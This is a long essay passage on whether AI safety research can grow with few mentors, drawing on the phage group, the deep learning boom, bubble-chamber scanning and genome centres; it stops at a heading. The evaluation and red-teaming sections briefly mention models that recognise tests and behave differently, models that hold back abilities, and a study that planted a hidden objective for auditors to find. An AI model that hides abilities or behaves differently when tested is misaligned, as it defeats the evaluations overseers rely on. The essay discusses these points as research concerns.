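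In *The development of a scientific specialty*, the sociologist Nicholas Mullins (1972) centred his account of the phage group on these personal ties. He described four stages. The group began as a few people who shared an approach to a problem, then became a network of researchers who kept in touch, then a cluster of teachers, students and colleagues at a few institutions, and finally an established specialty. On this account, the course was most important in the second stage, when it brought scattered people into contact, while longer relations between teachers and students sustained the third.

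Mullins later built a general theory of scientific groups from this case. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, a successful cluster disperses because its students become successful themselves and no single institution can hold them all. A group needs a research programme to get that far, and most groups do not succeed. These failures limit the phage group's use as a model, because other small groups may have taught just as hard without producing a field.

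### How much of molecular biology the phage group built

Some accounts give molecular biology several origins, rather than tracing all of it to Delbrück, Luria and Hershey, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1969. If those accounts are right, the field's history gives weaker support to the view that a small founding group can train a large field. Much of the best-known history comes from the phage group and its admirers, including a volume of essays that colleagues published in Delbrück's honour in 1966.

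Wyatt (1972), in *When does Information become Knowledge?*, wrote that molecular biology was generally accepted to have begun with a 1944 paper by Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty. The three worked at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, outside the phage group, and found evidence in pneumonia bacteria that DNA can carry hereditary traits. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, quotes a different view from a group of British experts, who said in 1968 that the subject rested largely on the concepts of physics, chemistry and mathematics, without mentioning biology.

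*Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* treats the phage group as one of a few centres around which an international network formed after the war. Another was a British unit that studied the structure of biological molecules. Chisholm's guide to the histories, *Deep Reads* (2014), describes molecular biology as combining this structural work with the genetics that spread from the phage group, and also gives the Paris laboratory a large role. Chisholm cites the historian Soraya de Chadarevian, who objects to telling the history of science through a small circle of heroes and draws attention to technicians, administrators and post-war politics.

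The traditions mixed early, so the credit is hard to divide. Rollin Hotchkiss, one of Delbrück's first six students, came from the Rockefeller Institute, and in 1950 he was studying how DNA transforms pneumonia bacteria, the phenomenon in Avery's paper. A count of the phage course's alumni would include him, although he owed much of his training and his main research problem to another group.

This dispute matters to the argument about mentors because it concerns how many teachers the field started with. In the better-supported account, the field also drew on crystallographers in Britain, biochemists in New York and microbiologists in Paris, so it began with a much larger number of experienced researchers and each had to train far fewer people. If three people had founded the whole field, each would have had an enormous number of scientific descendants.

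### What a short course needs

The phage course could replace part of a long apprenticeship because its students already had most of the general skills of research, and they learned on standard materials, in experiments that took a day and gave a number they could check. The course did not teach them how to choose a research programme, but Delbrück and Luria had largely settled on one, and a newcomer could do useful work within it for years before needing to invent another.

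AI safety has some of these advantages. Its researchers share software and benchmarks, and many experiments on language models take hours or days. A short course could plausibly teach a good physicist or programmer to run such experiments. MATS calls the people who do this work Iterators. But the field has less agreement on which results matter. A student can check whether a method makes today's model refuse a dangerous request, but cannot look up whether the method would still work on a much more capable system. Judging that takes the kind of taste that the phage researchers seem to have acquired over years of contact, and the phage treaty is no substitute for that taste.

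The phage students also had positions to return to. Of the first six, five already held research posts or fellowships and the sixth was a graduate student. They could use their new methods in their home laboratories, with a salary and often with assistants. Most people who finish an AI safety fellowship still have to find a job, and after a three-week course they would have to start looking sooner.

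## The deep learning boom, a field that grew with few senior researchers

Like phage research, deep learning started with a small group of researchers, but it grew far larger and faster. Deep learning means training neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units, with the units arranged in many layers. Training uses examples to adjust the strength of the connections until the network's answers improve. In 2012 only a minority of machine learning researchers worked on deep learning, but a few years later it was the field's main approach.

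Too few people had worked on deep networks before 2012 to supervise everyone who later joined the field. Newcomers learned a great deal from public code, online courses and benchmarks (standard tests that score every attempt). But many had already learned to do research in neighbouring fields, so the boom is weaker evidence than its size suggests against the idea that mentor scarcity limits growth.

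### The groups that worked on deep networks before 2012

In 2004 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to fund a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. CIFAR (2024) lists Yoshua Bengio and David Fleet among the other proposers. *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (2014) describes an invitation-only group of computer scientists, neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists, who had little money and worked on a subject most academics ignored. About 15 people came to an early meeting in Vancouver. Hinton, Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York each led a research group, and a few other groups, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Switzerland, worked on deep networks outside the programme. There is no reliable count, but there were probably no more than a couple of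 dozen such groups worldwide.

Much of this history comes from CIFAR and the people it funded, who had some reason to stress how isolated they were. But others remember it the same way. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning", and says minds only started to change after striking results on a widely understood benchmark.

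That benchmark was ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a deep network. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and theirs got all five wrong for about 15 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26 per cent for the next-best team. The three presented the network that December at NeurIPS, now the largest machine learning conference. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), which studies researchers during the shift to deep learning, treats this as the start of the boom.

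### How fast the field grew

Attendance at NeurIPS is the longest continuous record of the field's growth. The figures up to 2025 come from NeurIPS's 2025 fact sheet, and the 2026 figure comes from Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*.

| Year | People attending NeurIPS |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,354 |
| 2012 | 1,676 |
| 2014 | 2,581 |
| 2017 | 8,008 |
| 2019 | 13,000 |
| 2024 | 19,756 |
| 2025 | About 26,400 |
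| 2026 | About 35,000 |

Attendance at NeurIPS grew by 11 per cent a year from 2010 to 2012, by 34 per cent a year from 2012 to 2019, and by 15 per cent a year after 2019. Attendance is a rough measure of the number of researchers, because many people attend to recruit staff or sell products, and some have attended online since 2020. The conference also covers all of machine learning, so part of the growth came from people who would have attended anyway and only changed their methods.

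The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which LeCun, Bengio and others founded in 2013, focuses on deep learning. It received 67 submissions in its first year and about 60,000 for its 2027 meeting, according to a post by the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026). Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026.

Recent paper counts exaggerate how many people have entered the field, because AI tools now help each person write more. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before formal review, rose from about 9,900 in September 2016 to 40,400 in September 2026. Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, reports that arXiv's AI category grew about sixfold in the last two of those years. In October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, but it still received 42,000 papers that month (Times Higher Education, *Submissions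 to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). Attendance between 2012 and 2019 is therefore a better guide to how quickly people joined.

Many new AI researchers went to work for companies. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, about 41 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2011, and about the same share went to universities. By 2022, 71 per cent went into industry and 20 per cent to universities. Many of those who joined companies might otherwise have become professors and trained students.

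### What newcomers learned from

Before the boom, a group that wanted to train a new kind of network often had to write much of the underlying code itself, including the part that calculated how each connection should change. Google's TensorFlow, released in 2015, and Facebook's PyTorch, released about a year later, do this calculation automatically. Researchers also began to post their papers on arXiv months before a conference, often with the code. A beginner could download a working system, run it the same day and change one part of it.

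This made tacit knowledge much less of an obstacle than it was for the laser builders Harry Collins studied. Unlike the articles those builders wrote, a working program has to contain nearly all the details that affect its result, including ones its author would never have thought to mention. Someone who copies the program gets those details and can find out which ones matter by removing them one at a time.

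Online courses taught the basic techniques to very large classes. About 100,000 people signed up for the machine learning course that Andrew Ng of Stanford put online in 2011, although most people who start such courses do not finish them. Companies also set up residencies, such as the year-long one that Google began in 2016, in which people from other backgrounds worked on research projects with the company's staff. The residencies still relied on mentors, who were experienced researchers the companies had hired, often from universities.

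Benchmarks, which predate the boom, were the closest substitute for a supervisor. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts that a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download, and that ranking methods by their results on shared data became routine. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four components of a benchmark: a problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a way of calculating the score, and a public ranking.

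MNIST is a set of 70,000 handwritten digits. A beginner trains a network on 60,000 of them and tests it on the other 10,000. It identifies 95 per cent correctly, but the ranking shows that other people's networks score more than 99 per cent, so she knows without asking anyone that something is wrong. She makes the connections change more slowly during training, and the score rises to 97 per cent. She adds a layer and it falls. In a weekend she can try fifty changes and begin to predict which ones will help. A supervisor who met her for an hour a week could not have commented on all fifty.

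A beginner can learn from the score because it arrives quickly, comes from data the network has not seen, and can be compared with the work of experts. But it shows only that an attempt failed, and she has to find the reason by reading other people's code or running more experiments. It also can't show her whether reading digits is a problem worth working on. The people who built the benchmark decided that for everyone who used it, much as Delbrück and Luria did when they chose the phages. A few researchers with good taste can direct thousands of people in this way, but a bad choice misdirects just as many.

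A public score probably made hiring easier too. A high place in a respected ranking gives an employer some evidence of a stranger's skill, without the personal reference that AI safety employers rely on.

The growth figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. Salaries rose and computing became cheaper in the same years, so it is hard to say how much benchmarks contributed. Nobody ran an experiment that gave some newcomers a benchmark and others a supervisor.

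### Weak scholarship and fragile scores

By 2018 some researchers thought that standards had slipped. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt described four faults they saw in many papers. Some papers presented speculation as explanation. Others credited a new design with a gain that came from careful tuning. Papers often used mathematics to impress readers rather than to clarify an argument, and they used technical terms with suggestive or shifting meanings. Lipton and Steinhardt named the field's rapid growth as one possible cause, because it left fewer experienced reviewers per paper, and they argued that less experienced reviewers were more likely to let such faults through. They also blamed incentives, but did not measure how much either cause contributed.

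*Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) collects several studies that found benchmark results surprisingly fragile. Which method scored best often depended more on the choice of test set than on the methods. A network usually starts training with random connection strengths, so two runs of the same program get different scores, and this difference could be larger than the reported improvement. A beginner who tries twenty ideas once each and keeps the one with the best score may therefore have picked it by luck. The score alone gives her no reason to repeat the runs, but an experienced supervisor would tell her to. These problems appeared in published work, however, so supervision did not reliably prevent them.

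Benchmarks can also narrow a field. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises Koch and Peterson's argument that several rival approaches to machine learning faded quickly around 2014, partly because the tests suited deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with more data and computing power. If researchers can publish well only by beating the best score, the safest choice is to improve a proven method slightly. But the rivals may have faded mainly because they worked less well, and the history is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

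### The strain on peer review

At the large conferences, about three researchers review each paper and a more senior area chair weighs their reports. *Rejoinder: The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2026) asserts that the supply of qualified reviewers cannot keep pace with submissions. If that is right, the boom has left the field short of reviewers, even though it avoided a shortage of teachers.

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it by giving a sample of submissions to two independent committees. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that in each experiment the second committee rejected roughly half of the papers the first had accepted. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the second would have rejected about three quarters of the first's choices. The reviewers therefore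 did better than chance, but the outcome for a paper near the borderline depended heavily on luck. In 2021, each committee also picked between 25 and 29 papers for special prominence, and they agreed on three.

These experiments give little support to the idea that rapid growth made reviewing less reliable, though they are often cited as evidence for it. Submissions rose more than fivefold between 2014 and 2021, while the overlap between the two committees' lists only fell from 50 to 49 per cent. Reviewing was already unreliable when the field was much smaller, and the people who joined in those years don't seem to have made it much worse.

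Later figures from ICLR show some deterioration, though not the kind that careless or inexperienced reviewers would cause. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) analysed the scores that reviewers gave before any discussion. Between 2023 and 2025 the number of reviewed papers more than doubled, but reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before. Instead, the scores of different papers drew closer together, and clear recommendations to accept fell from 12.0 to 7.8 per cent of all ratings. The new papers may have been mostly middling, or reviewers may have become reluctant to give high marks. Either way, ordinary disagreement between reviewers now decides more cases. The same paper estimates by simulation that ICLR's chance of rejecting a paper in the top tenth was about 13 per cent in 2023 and will be 25 per cent for 2027. Most of the decline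 in the last year came from changes in procedure, namely fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale.

ICLR has found it easier to recruit reviewers than to recruit senior people to oversee them. The following growth rates come from numbers in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026).

| Growth from 2024 to 2025 | ICLR | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 60% | 38% |
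| Reviewers | 105% | 50% |
| Area chairs | 32% | 19% |

A list of reviewers doesn't show how much time or experience each person has, and conferences now ask many authors to review in return for submitting. The number of NeurIPS area chairs in 2025 is also uncertain. The table uses 1,663, but NeurIPS's fact sheet lists 1,985, and by that count the number of area chairs kept up with submissions. A smaller case suggests that experienced reviewers are hard to recruit. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people, mostly from its lists of the best past reviewers, to judge proposals for its 2026 workshops, and recruited 353.

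The shortage of qualified reviewers has started to affect newcomers directly. For 2027, ICLR limited authors who have never published at a major conference to one submission without a qualified reviewer as a co-author, citing a scarcity of such reviewers. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the rule blocks under 4 per cent of submissions, but the newest authors lead about three-quarters of the blocked papers. Newcomers could teach themselves deep learning with little help, but they now need a co-author who is qualified to review if they want ICLR to consider more than one of their papers, and those who learned alone may have nobody to ask.

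In November 2026 many authors called ICLR's rejections arbitrary, and the organisers replied that they had to turn some papers away after an influx of badly written AI-generated work, according to Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026). That part of the strain comes from how easily AI can produce papers, and it would exist even if every new researcher had an excellent supervisor.

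### Professors who left for companies

The boom also drew teachers out of universities. Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013, the year he stopped directing the CIFAR programme, and Facebook hired LeCun that year to lead its AI research. Attendance at NeurIPS still quadrupled between 2013 and 2017. If a shortage of mentors had been what limited the field's growth, one would expect these departures to have slowed it.

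By one measure, the departures did harm the students left behind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was clear for departures of tenured professors, professors at leading universities and specialists in deep learning. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that the students learned less about AI. So even with free code and courses available, students seem not to have fully replaced what the professors would have taught them.

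However, founding a company is different from doing good research, and the study does not show what the professors achieved in their new jobs. Some of them supervised interns, residents and junior staff there, with far more computing power than a university could offer. The field therefore kept some of their mentoring.

### Experienced researchers in neighbouring fields

Defenders of the mentor-scarcity view can object that deep learning was never really short of mentors. Machine learning already had thousands of trained researchers, and statistics, physics and computer vision had many more. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* points out that NeurIPS and ICML, both long-established conferences, had published much of the work that deep learning built on, and that many of ICLR's founders were central contributors to both. A professor who had spent twenty years on other methods could still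 teach a student to design a fair comparison, read the literature and drop a bad idea.

Rough arithmetic supports this objection. If the 1,676 people who attended NeurIPS in 2012 had trained enough people to account for the growth in attendance by 2019, each would have trained about seven people in seven years, an ordinary load for a professor. If the 15 or so people at the CIFAR meeting had trained them all, each would have needed to train about 750. Some of the 2012 attendees couldn't supervise and some of the 2019 attendees weren't trainees, but the gap between the two results is too wide for that to matter much.

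The neighbours could not teach deep learning itself at first, though, because few of them had done it and many had dismissed it. They had to learn it too, mostly without joining Hinton's group. Computer vision researchers, for example, already used ImageNet and could see how far their own methods had fallen behind. They could then download a deep network and test it on familiar problems. Like the phage course, the code and benchmarks quickly gave trained scientists a new speciality, but they could do this for thousands of people a year rather than sixteen.

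The objection is weaker for the later years of the boom, when more entrants were students who had never done research. Many of them presumably learned from people only a year or two ahead. That worked well enough for the field to keep growing, but it may have caused some of the weak scholarship that Lipton and Steinhardt complained about.

AI safety also has a large supply of experienced researchers in neighbouring fields who could move into it. NeurIPS alone attracts many times more people than AI safety has technical researchers, and many attendees already know how to train and test language models. In 2012, many sceptics were convinced by a single ImageNet score that they should move into deep learning, and the same result gave them a clear problem to work on.

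### Which parts of AI safety have a score

Some safety problems come close to the ImageNet pattern. A researcher who wants to make a language model refuse dangerous requests can try a standard set of attacks on it and count how many succeed. The test takes hours, anyone can repeat it, and a beginner can compare the result with published ones. The researcher also has to check that the model still answers harmless questions, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. This kind of work should be able to absorb newcomers quickly, especially programmers and machine learning researchers.

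For other problems, researchers can score only a similar problem that stands in for the real one. One long-standing worry is that people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Those systems do not exist yet, so Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a stronger model on the weak model's answers, including its mistakes, and measured how much of the performance gap it closed. For example, if the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong model gets 90 per cent when trained on correct answers and 80 per cent when trained on the weak model's answers, it has closed two-thirds of the gap. A beginner can work to raise that number, but it takes experience to judge whether the weak model resembles a human supervisor closely enough for the result to apply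 to people supervising far more capable systems.

A safety score can also rise for the wrong reason. Richard Ren and colleagues, in *Safetywashing* (2024), compared models' results on many safety benchmarks with their general ability, and found that more capable models did better on many of them. Someone who improved such a score might have learned a good deal about training models without improving safety more than ordinary progress would have. Unlike the networks entered in ImageNet, a model may also be able to recognise a test and behave differently in real use, which makes a good result weaker evidence of safety.

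Much of the remaining work has no score. A researcher deciding which kinds of failure deserve attention, or someone drafting rules for AI companies, may wait years to find out whether they chose well, and then learn it from a single case. Neither can make fifty attempts in a weekend, so they still depend on the judgement of people who have seen more cases.

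## The view that research can be divided into work that needs little mentoring

AI safety may need experienced people to choose its questions and judge the answers, but they can turn some of the work in between into written procedures that people with brief training can follow. This is called routinization. If it works, a mentor who can guide only three beginners towards independence might direct thirty people who each do one well-defined task, and the field could grow without waiting for more mentors.

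Particle physics in the 1960s and genome research in the 1990s both grew quickly in this way. But the routine work still needed supervisors, teachers and experts for the awkward cases, and it did not replace the usual training of researchers.

### Scanning bubble-chamber photographs

A bubble chamber is a tank of liquid, usually hydrogen, kept just below its boiling point. A charged particle leaves a trail of bubbles in the liquid, and cameras photograph the trail from three angles. Galison (1992), in *Fortran, physics, and human nature*, writes that in the late 1950s and 1960s the chambers "buried physicists" in photographs, first thousands and eventually millions. Physicists could not examine them all, so laboratories hired people without physics degrees to do it.

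In *Analysis of Bubble Chamber Data*, Humphrey and Rosenfeld (1963) describe how Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley divided the work. A scanner looked through the film on a projection table and noted each interesting event, such as a collision or decay, following instructions written for that experiment. The notes became a master list, from which a physicist chose a class of events to measure. An operator then guided a cross hair along each track while a machine recorded its position. Computer programs reconstructed the tracks in three dimensions and worked out which particles could have made them.

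By 1963 the group had the equivalent of about 60 full-time scanning and measuring technicians, and 20 more for maintenance. It also had about 20 physicists with doctorates, 20 graduate students and 20 computing staff, not counting the people who built and ran the chambers. Its four measuring machines could measure about 140,000 events a year. In the mid-1950s, the groups Alvarez knew that used an older kind of chamber averaged one or two events a day.

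Laboratories selected and taught their scanners with some care. The Weizmann Institute's *The Scanners’ Story* (2014) describes the scanners, mostly women, who worked at the Israeli institute from the 1960s until 1980, up to twenty at a time. Applicants had to pass a series of tests. Good eyesight, coordination and attention to detail mattered. Every Thursday the scanners stopped work for a few hours to hear lectures, including some on the physics behind the tracks. A practised scanner could tell in less than a second whether a picture contained anything of interest.

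Beginners were useful while they were still learning, at least on the measuring machines. *Round-Table Discussion on Bubble Chambers* (Alvarez, 1966) shows a typical daily report from one machine. Experienced operators measured about 124 vertices (points where tracks meet) an hour, and two operators marked as inexperienced measured about 77. Instruction took up only half an hour of the machine's day. These figures cover one day and two beginners, but a beginner who already works at 60 per cent of normal speed costs an employer little.

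### How the laboratories caught mistakes

Berkeley usually scanned its film at least twice, and the Weizmann scanners went over theirs two or three times to be sure. Two independent scans also give an estimate of how many events both missed. Suppose one scanner finds 90 events and a second finds 80, including 72 of the first scanner's 90. The second scanner has found 80 per cent of the first one's events. If her 80 events are also 80 per cent of all the events on the film, the film contains about 100. Together the two have found 98, so about two are still missing.

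The estimate is too low if some events are hard for everyone to see. The physicist Uri Karshon's doctoral research at the Weizmann Institute depended on such events, in which a very short track appeared with no visible origin. He credits the scanners with making the work possible.

Measurements had a stricter test. A collision does not change the total energy or momentum, so the totals for the particles going in and coming out must match. At Berkeley, a program made the smallest adjustment to the measured values that would balance them. If that adjustment was too large, either somebody had measured a track badly or the program had assumed the wrong particles. The operator did not have to understand this test, and no physicist had to watch her work.

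The checks took little effort for each event but were wasteful overall. According to Humphrey and Rosenfeld, only about half of the measurements ended up in published results. The others had failed and needed repeating, lay outside the accepted part of the chamber, or fitted no interesting hypothesis.

At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, a computer eventually gave scanners this feedback directly, by prompting them for corrections or more measurements. Madeleine Znoy, a former scanner whose recollections CERN has published, once scanned 750 pictures in a four-hour shift. The physicists thought she must have missed something, but by her account everything was correct.

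### The limit on hiring at Berkeley

The Berkeley group at first grew by hiring technicians and building more measuring machines. At about six machines it reached what Alvarez said was in effect a ceiling on manpower. He estimated that measuring a million events a year this way would have taken about 1,000 employees. As the group grew, a larger share of its staff supervised, coordinated or chased up unfinished work, so average output per employee fell. Alvarez thought the group's work would probably have stopped without these support staff.

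Better machines let the group keep growing. One operator on the new Spiral Reader could often measure more than 150 events an hour. The whole scanning and measuring staff averaged about five events per hour of work in 1966, up from about one in 1960. Alvarez expected the group to reach a rate of a million events a year by the end of 1966.

Routinization therefore meant that the group no longer needed a physicist for every few events, but it exposed shortages of coordination and money. Like the growing firms Edith Penrose described, the group needed more coordination. It also needed more money, which Alvarez named as the reason measuring groups could not simply get bigger.

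### The genome sequencing centres

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, set out to read the order of about three billion chemical units, called bases, in human DNA. Its machines could read only several hundred bases at a time, so technicians prepared short fragments of DNA and loaded them into the machines, and software used the overlaps to put the fragments in order. Twenty centres in six countries took part, but five did most of the sequencing. One of these, the Sanger Centre near Cambridge in England, grew from 17 staff in 1993 to more than 500 by about 2000, or roughly 60 per cent a year. It hired many people without degrees for its production work.

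A program called Phred estimated the chance that the machine had misread each base. A score of 20 meant one chance in 100, and a score of 30 meant one in 1,000. Several fragments usually covered the same stretch of DNA, so a mistake in one showed up as a disagreement with the others. The project allowed at most one error in 10,000 bases in finished sequence. Where the software left a gap or could not settle a disagreement, specialists called finishers decided which experiments to run next. Their work took considerably more skill than loading the machines.

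The Sanger Centre and Washington University in St Louis spent most of the 1990s sequencing a small worm, and improved their procedures before they took on the human genome at full scale. After the main effort began in 1999, the share of the human genome available in draft rose from about a tenth to more than nine-tenths in about fifteen months. New sequencing machines arrived at the same time, so hiring explains only part of that speed.

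### Technicians needed teachers and careers

Someone in a routine post may need little research taste but still has a lot to learn. Tansey (2008), in *Keeping the culture alive*, draws on long interviews with 22 former technicians at the National Institute for Medical Research in London. Before the Second World War, scientists there mostly taught their own assistants whatever they needed, and many technicians paid for their own evening classes. After the war, a senior technician, Arthur Hemmings, organised courses in which experienced technicians, and sometimes scientists, lectured and demonstrated the basic techniques. The director at first refused to let technicians study during working hours but later allowed it. By the early 1960s, the institute expected them to take approved courses.

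Teaching therefore became more organised, and senior technicians took on much of it. This saved the scientists' time, but it depended on technicians staying long enough to become senior. In the 1930s a technician on the lower grade reached the top of the pay scale at about 30, and could then be promoted only when somebody on the higher grade left or died. Those who stayed were valuable for more than their teaching. One technician recalled that most scientists came and went, while the technicians knew how to run the laboratory and whom to ask for help.

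Some tasks that looked routine also involved tacit knowledge. Jon Marsh, who joined the institute in 1960, became one of two people in his division who could make the starch gels used to separate proteins. He had to remove the gas from the hot starch at exactly the right moment, which he judged by the starch's colour and floppiness. He learned the method by watching it done in another division.

The interviews probably make these careers look better than they usually were. The interviewers found some of the technicians through a meeting of the institute's pension club, so people who had left after a year or two were unlikely to be there.

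### Brooks's surgical team

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, described another way to divide work, which came from his colleague Harlan Mills. One excellent programmer, the "surgeon", designs and writes the program with nine people helping, instead of ten programmers each writing a part.

A copilot knows all the code, discusses the design and could take over, but the surgeon makes the decisions. An administrator handles money, staff and equipment, and an editor turns the surgeon's drafts into finished documentation. The administrator and the editor each have a secretary. A clerk keeps the records, a toolsmith builds the software tools the surgeon wants, and a tester looks for faults. The last member, an expert on the programming language, can serve two or three surgeons.

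This arrangement gives an expert more time for work that only an expert can do. It also makes a large project easier to coordinate, because in a 200-person project only the twenty surgeons have to agree on the design. Several of the helpers could come from outside the field. An AI safety researcher's administrator or editor would need to know little about AI, and a good toolsmith could come from almost any software company.

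The team does depend heavily on the surgeon's judgement. If the surgeon picks a poor question, nine other people spend their time on it too. Brooks also had only one small trial as evidence that the idea would work widely, though that trial had gone very well.

### What makes a task suitable

In both physics and genome research, scientists could separate a task from the rest of the project. A scanner could record an event without knowing what the physicist hoped to prove. The method also stayed the same long enough to justify the effort of teaching it, and checking a result took much less effort than having an expert do the work. Finally, people with more training were available to handle whatever the procedure did not cover. A task that lacks one of these features may still be worth handing over, but it will take up more of the experts' time.

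Writing the procedure also takes expert time. In the late 1950s, several Berkeley physicists were writing the program that balanced energy and momentum while a large pile of results went unanalysed. A distinguished visitor told Alvarez that this was foolish, and that the same people could get some important physics within a month or two by analysing the results by hand. But an experienced physicist could solve only a few of these problems a day, and the program eventually processed hundreds of thousands of events. If the group had changed its method a year later, however, the visitor would have been right.

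### Which AI safety work could become routine

Building research software is probably the best candidate for work that needs little mentoring. One engineer can write a tool for running experiments while another writes one for storing the results, and automatic tests catch many of the mistakes. An experienced engineer with no background in AI safety can supervise both. Researchers still have to explain what they need, and they may change their minds more often than a commercial customer would.

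Running evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do, is much like scanning film. If a test gives a model 200 computing tasks and a program marks the answers, a technician can run it on each new model by following instructions. Explaining the failures is the difficult part. The model may have lacked the ability, refused to try, or recognised the test and held back, or the software may have crashed. Two technicians could independently sort the same transcripts using a written guide, then pass any they disagreed about or could not place to a researcher.

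That would catch careless mistakes, but it might miss a mistake in the guide, because both technicians would follow it. Physicists could rely on the conservation of energy, but researchers have no comparable law for determining whether a model is hiding an ability.

In red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave before it is released to the public. Beginners can do this from a list of known tricks, and a success is often easy to recognise, although a chemist may have to judge whether the model's instructions for making a poison would work. If the testers fail, the model could be safe or they could have lacked imagination. Physicists dealt with a similar problem by using a program called FAKE to generate artificial events and see how often their analysis gave the wrong answer. AI researchers can similarly plant a fault in a model and see whether people find it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers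 trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the four teams asked to find it succeeded. Such a test measures how well people find the kind of fault that somebody thought to plant.

At the leading AI companies, putting safety methods into products is a separate job from research, but it also needs experienced people. MATS heard in interviews in late 2025 that the companies' researchers explore new ideas while other staff build them into models. A change that makes a model less likely to produce harmful answers must not make it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. The work takes senior engineering skills, which people usually acquire over years in industry, and the companies fill most of these posts from among their own engineers. This division of labour helps the field by letting it use people whom other employers have already trained.

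Newcomers cannot easily practise this work elsewhere. Some of the employers therefore suggested that training programmes give participants a large shared codebase to work on, so that they at least learn to navigate one and coordinate their changes. They also expected AI tools to reduce the need for junior technical staff within two to five years, which could make some routine posts short-lived.

Judging by the Berkeley group's staffing, a field would still need many experts even where its work can be made routine. The group had one physicist with a doctorate for every four technicians, and as many graduate students as physicists. The teams of fifty Iterators that some AI safety employers wanted in 2024 would have far fewer experts to direct them. Iterators are more skilled than scanners, but their work also varies more.

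### The risk of fixing the wrong question

People who follow a procedure tend to find what its writer expected. In 1956 the Berkeley physicists scanned the first film from a new chamber themselves, because nobody yet knew what to teach a scanner. They were looking for a little-understood family of particles and at first recorded nothing else. But several kept noticing another odd pattern and showed one another examples. The pattern came from a muon, a heavy relative of the electron, bringing two hydrogen nuclei close enough to fuse.

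A scanner with a list of the expected particles might well have passed over these tracks. Even the physicists had missed many of them, because a gap often separated the two parts of a track and they assumed the parts were unrelated.

AI safety could make this mistake on a larger scale. Hundreds of people might become very efficient at measuring how often chatbots refuse dangerous requests, while more serious failures occur in systems that nobody asked them to test. By then the field would have managers, tools and careers built around the old measurement, and it would be hard to change course.

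Experts can reduce this risk by studying the raw material before they write a procedure, as the physicists did, and by revising the procedure often. Berkeley's scanners received new instructions for each experiment, and its programs first tried the simple explanations of an event. Humphrey and Rosenfeld report that events which fitted none of these, or looked interesting for another reason, then went through a much more complex analysis. An AI safety organisation could likewise keep all its transcripts so that researchers can re-examine them with new questions. These precautions work only if experts have time to examine what the procedure leaves unexplained.

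Some physicists objected to the whole style of work. Times Higher Education's *The cloud men vs the counters*, a review of Galison's later history of the field, says that Alvarez's experiment needed about a hundred people to run smoothly and that the individual experimenter had lost control. Physicists who worked with electronic counters wanted that control back. Galison also examines a dispute over how to divide the work between people and machines. Alvarez wanted to keep human scanners because he thought they recognised patterns better than any computer could be made to. Others hoped to automate the scanning completely.

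### Where the next mentors would come from

A field that hires thirty technicians for each mentor may get a lot done and still have no more mentors ten years later. When the Weizmann Institute closed its scanning room in 1980, it offered the scanners jobs building particle detectors. Some took them, and many others moved into administration. Znoy went on to work on two of CERN's later experiments. Some of the former scanners became skilled in quite different technical work. These were good careers, but they did not lead to directing research.

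Technicians sometimes advanced further when their employers educated them. In 1899 the drug manufacturer Henry Wellcome's laboratories in London took on six boys from a local school. According to Tansey, the boys rotated through sections to learn a wide range of methods, and the laboratories encouraged them to study. Two of the six took degrees, joined the scientific staff and eventually became Fellows of the Royal Society. One of them later directed research at another drug company. But the laboratories had looked for boys who were good at science, and Tansey calls their encouragement of academic study most unusual. Similarly, in Brooks's surgical team, only the copilot is well placed to learn the surgeon's job.

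Defenders of routinization can answer that technicians don't need to become mentors if their work frees up time for the existing ones. At Berkeley the technicians worked alongside twenty graduate students, who could learn to analyse far more events than they could have measured themselves.

Whether this helps depends on how much time it saves the researcher. Suppose she spends twenty hours a week on experiments that technicians could run. If directing the technicians takes ten hours, she gains ten, enough to give five more students two hours each. If correcting their work and dealing with exceptions takes fifteen, she can take on only two more students. She may also prefer to spend the saved time on her own research, which would give the field more results but no additional mentoring.

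## The view that something other than mentors is scarce

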